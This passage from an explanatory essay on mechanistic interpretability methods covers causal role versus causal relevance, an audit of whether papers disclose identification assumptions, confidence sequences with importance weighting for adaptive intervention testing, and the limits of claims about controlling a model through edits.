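A component could score 1 on both measures and we still wouldn't know what it computes. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. They recommend stating the operation it is thought to perform and deriving predictions from that, including what should *not* change. If the language latent from the running example represents national languages, steering with it should make "Turkish" more likely after "In Turkey, people commonly speak" but should hardly affect a sentence about Turkey's capital. If it just promotes words related to Turkey,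 steering should also make "Ankara" more likely in the sentence about the capital. A test on the first prompt alone can't distinguish these accounts.

### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what happened under an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, a researcher also needs assumptions that rule out the alternatives, for example that a patch did not activate a dormant path, or that an ablation removed every copy of the information.

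Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu judged that none had a full test that could falsify an assumption, though three had a partial one. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how these methods fail, and one of them was by Makelov and colleagues.

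The audit again found no dedicated section in a larger set of 30 papers. It counted 19 that substituted validation for identification when coder disagreements were resolved strictly, and 26 when they were resolved permissively.

These counts don't show how common the practice is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people coded the larger set from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts don't usually show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the zero out of 30 adds almost no evidence to the zero out of ten.

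The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification. When another coder's labels were compared with the strict results, kappa fell to 0.08 and 0.25. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case because it shows how unclear the papers are, but it could equally show that the coding rules are unclear.

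The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions behind it, test or stress-test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. In an alignment search, for example, running the search on an untrained network would test whether the map could have created the alignment.

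### Choosing interventions along the way

Researchers rarely fix all their interventions in advance. They look at the results after 100 tests, then stop if the score looks good or try more edits like those that failed. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the number of tests was fixed beforehand. If researchers recompute the interval each time they check the results, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises above 5%.

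Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

where θ is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and edits. Because the guarantee covers all n at once, the researcher can stop whenever she likes.

Looking for failures creates a different problem, because it inflates the measured failure rate. Suppose an explanation fails for 10% of all edits. If a researcher draws 70% of her edits at random and picks the other 30% from the kind that fails, she will see failures in 37% of tests (0.7 × 10% + 30%). Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the edit's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the sampling she used. Each failure gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, which brings the estimate back to 10%. The researcher may use all earlier results to decide how to sample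 the next edit, but she must decide before seeing its result. She must also keep drawing some edits from the original distribution, so that no single result gets a very large weight.

The number of tests needed depends on how the intervals are computed. To establish that the 13 heads recover at least 90% of GPT-2's preference, a simple method needed 1,875 tests, while one that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 102. Aiming tests at likely failures was more useful for finding failures than for this kind of certification, where it roughly doubled the number of tests for one simplified digit network, from 64 to 131. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best also needs a stricter error limit for each, such as 5% divided by the number of circuits.

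These methods make effect estimates trustworthy, but Asiaee stresses that they don't identify the mechanism. A valid interval around the 46.7% from the MLP patch would still describe an effect that runs through a path the model doesn't normally use.

### Claims about control

To claim control over a model is to claim that a certain edit, at a certain strength, changes the output in a certain way on certain prompts. Making the edit on a sample of those prompts measures that effect directly, subject only to sampling error. If a developer wants to raise the output of the two-coordinate network, patching along the diagonal works, and it doesn't matter for her purpose that the network never uses that path. Makelov and colleagues make the same allowance for fact editing, since an editor is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

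Observation does not directly measure an edit's effect. Guo and colleagues proved that a record of activations and outputs may not even determine whether that effect is positive or negative.

A researcher can also expose the errors of earlier interventions by running further ones, though she has to think of the right test. Ablating a and b together shows the redundancy that single ablations missed, and patching a whole activation can show that a direction's effect came through a dormant path.

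Evidence of control is still limited to the conditions tested. The average ablation effect Munigety measured fell by half when he rephrased the prompts. Edits can also have unwanted or incomplete effects elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues note that they judged fact edits mainly by whether the edited fact changed, and they cite other work in which logically related facts often didn't change. A developer who edits a model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can test the edit by asking which country the tower is in, without knowing where the model stores the fact.
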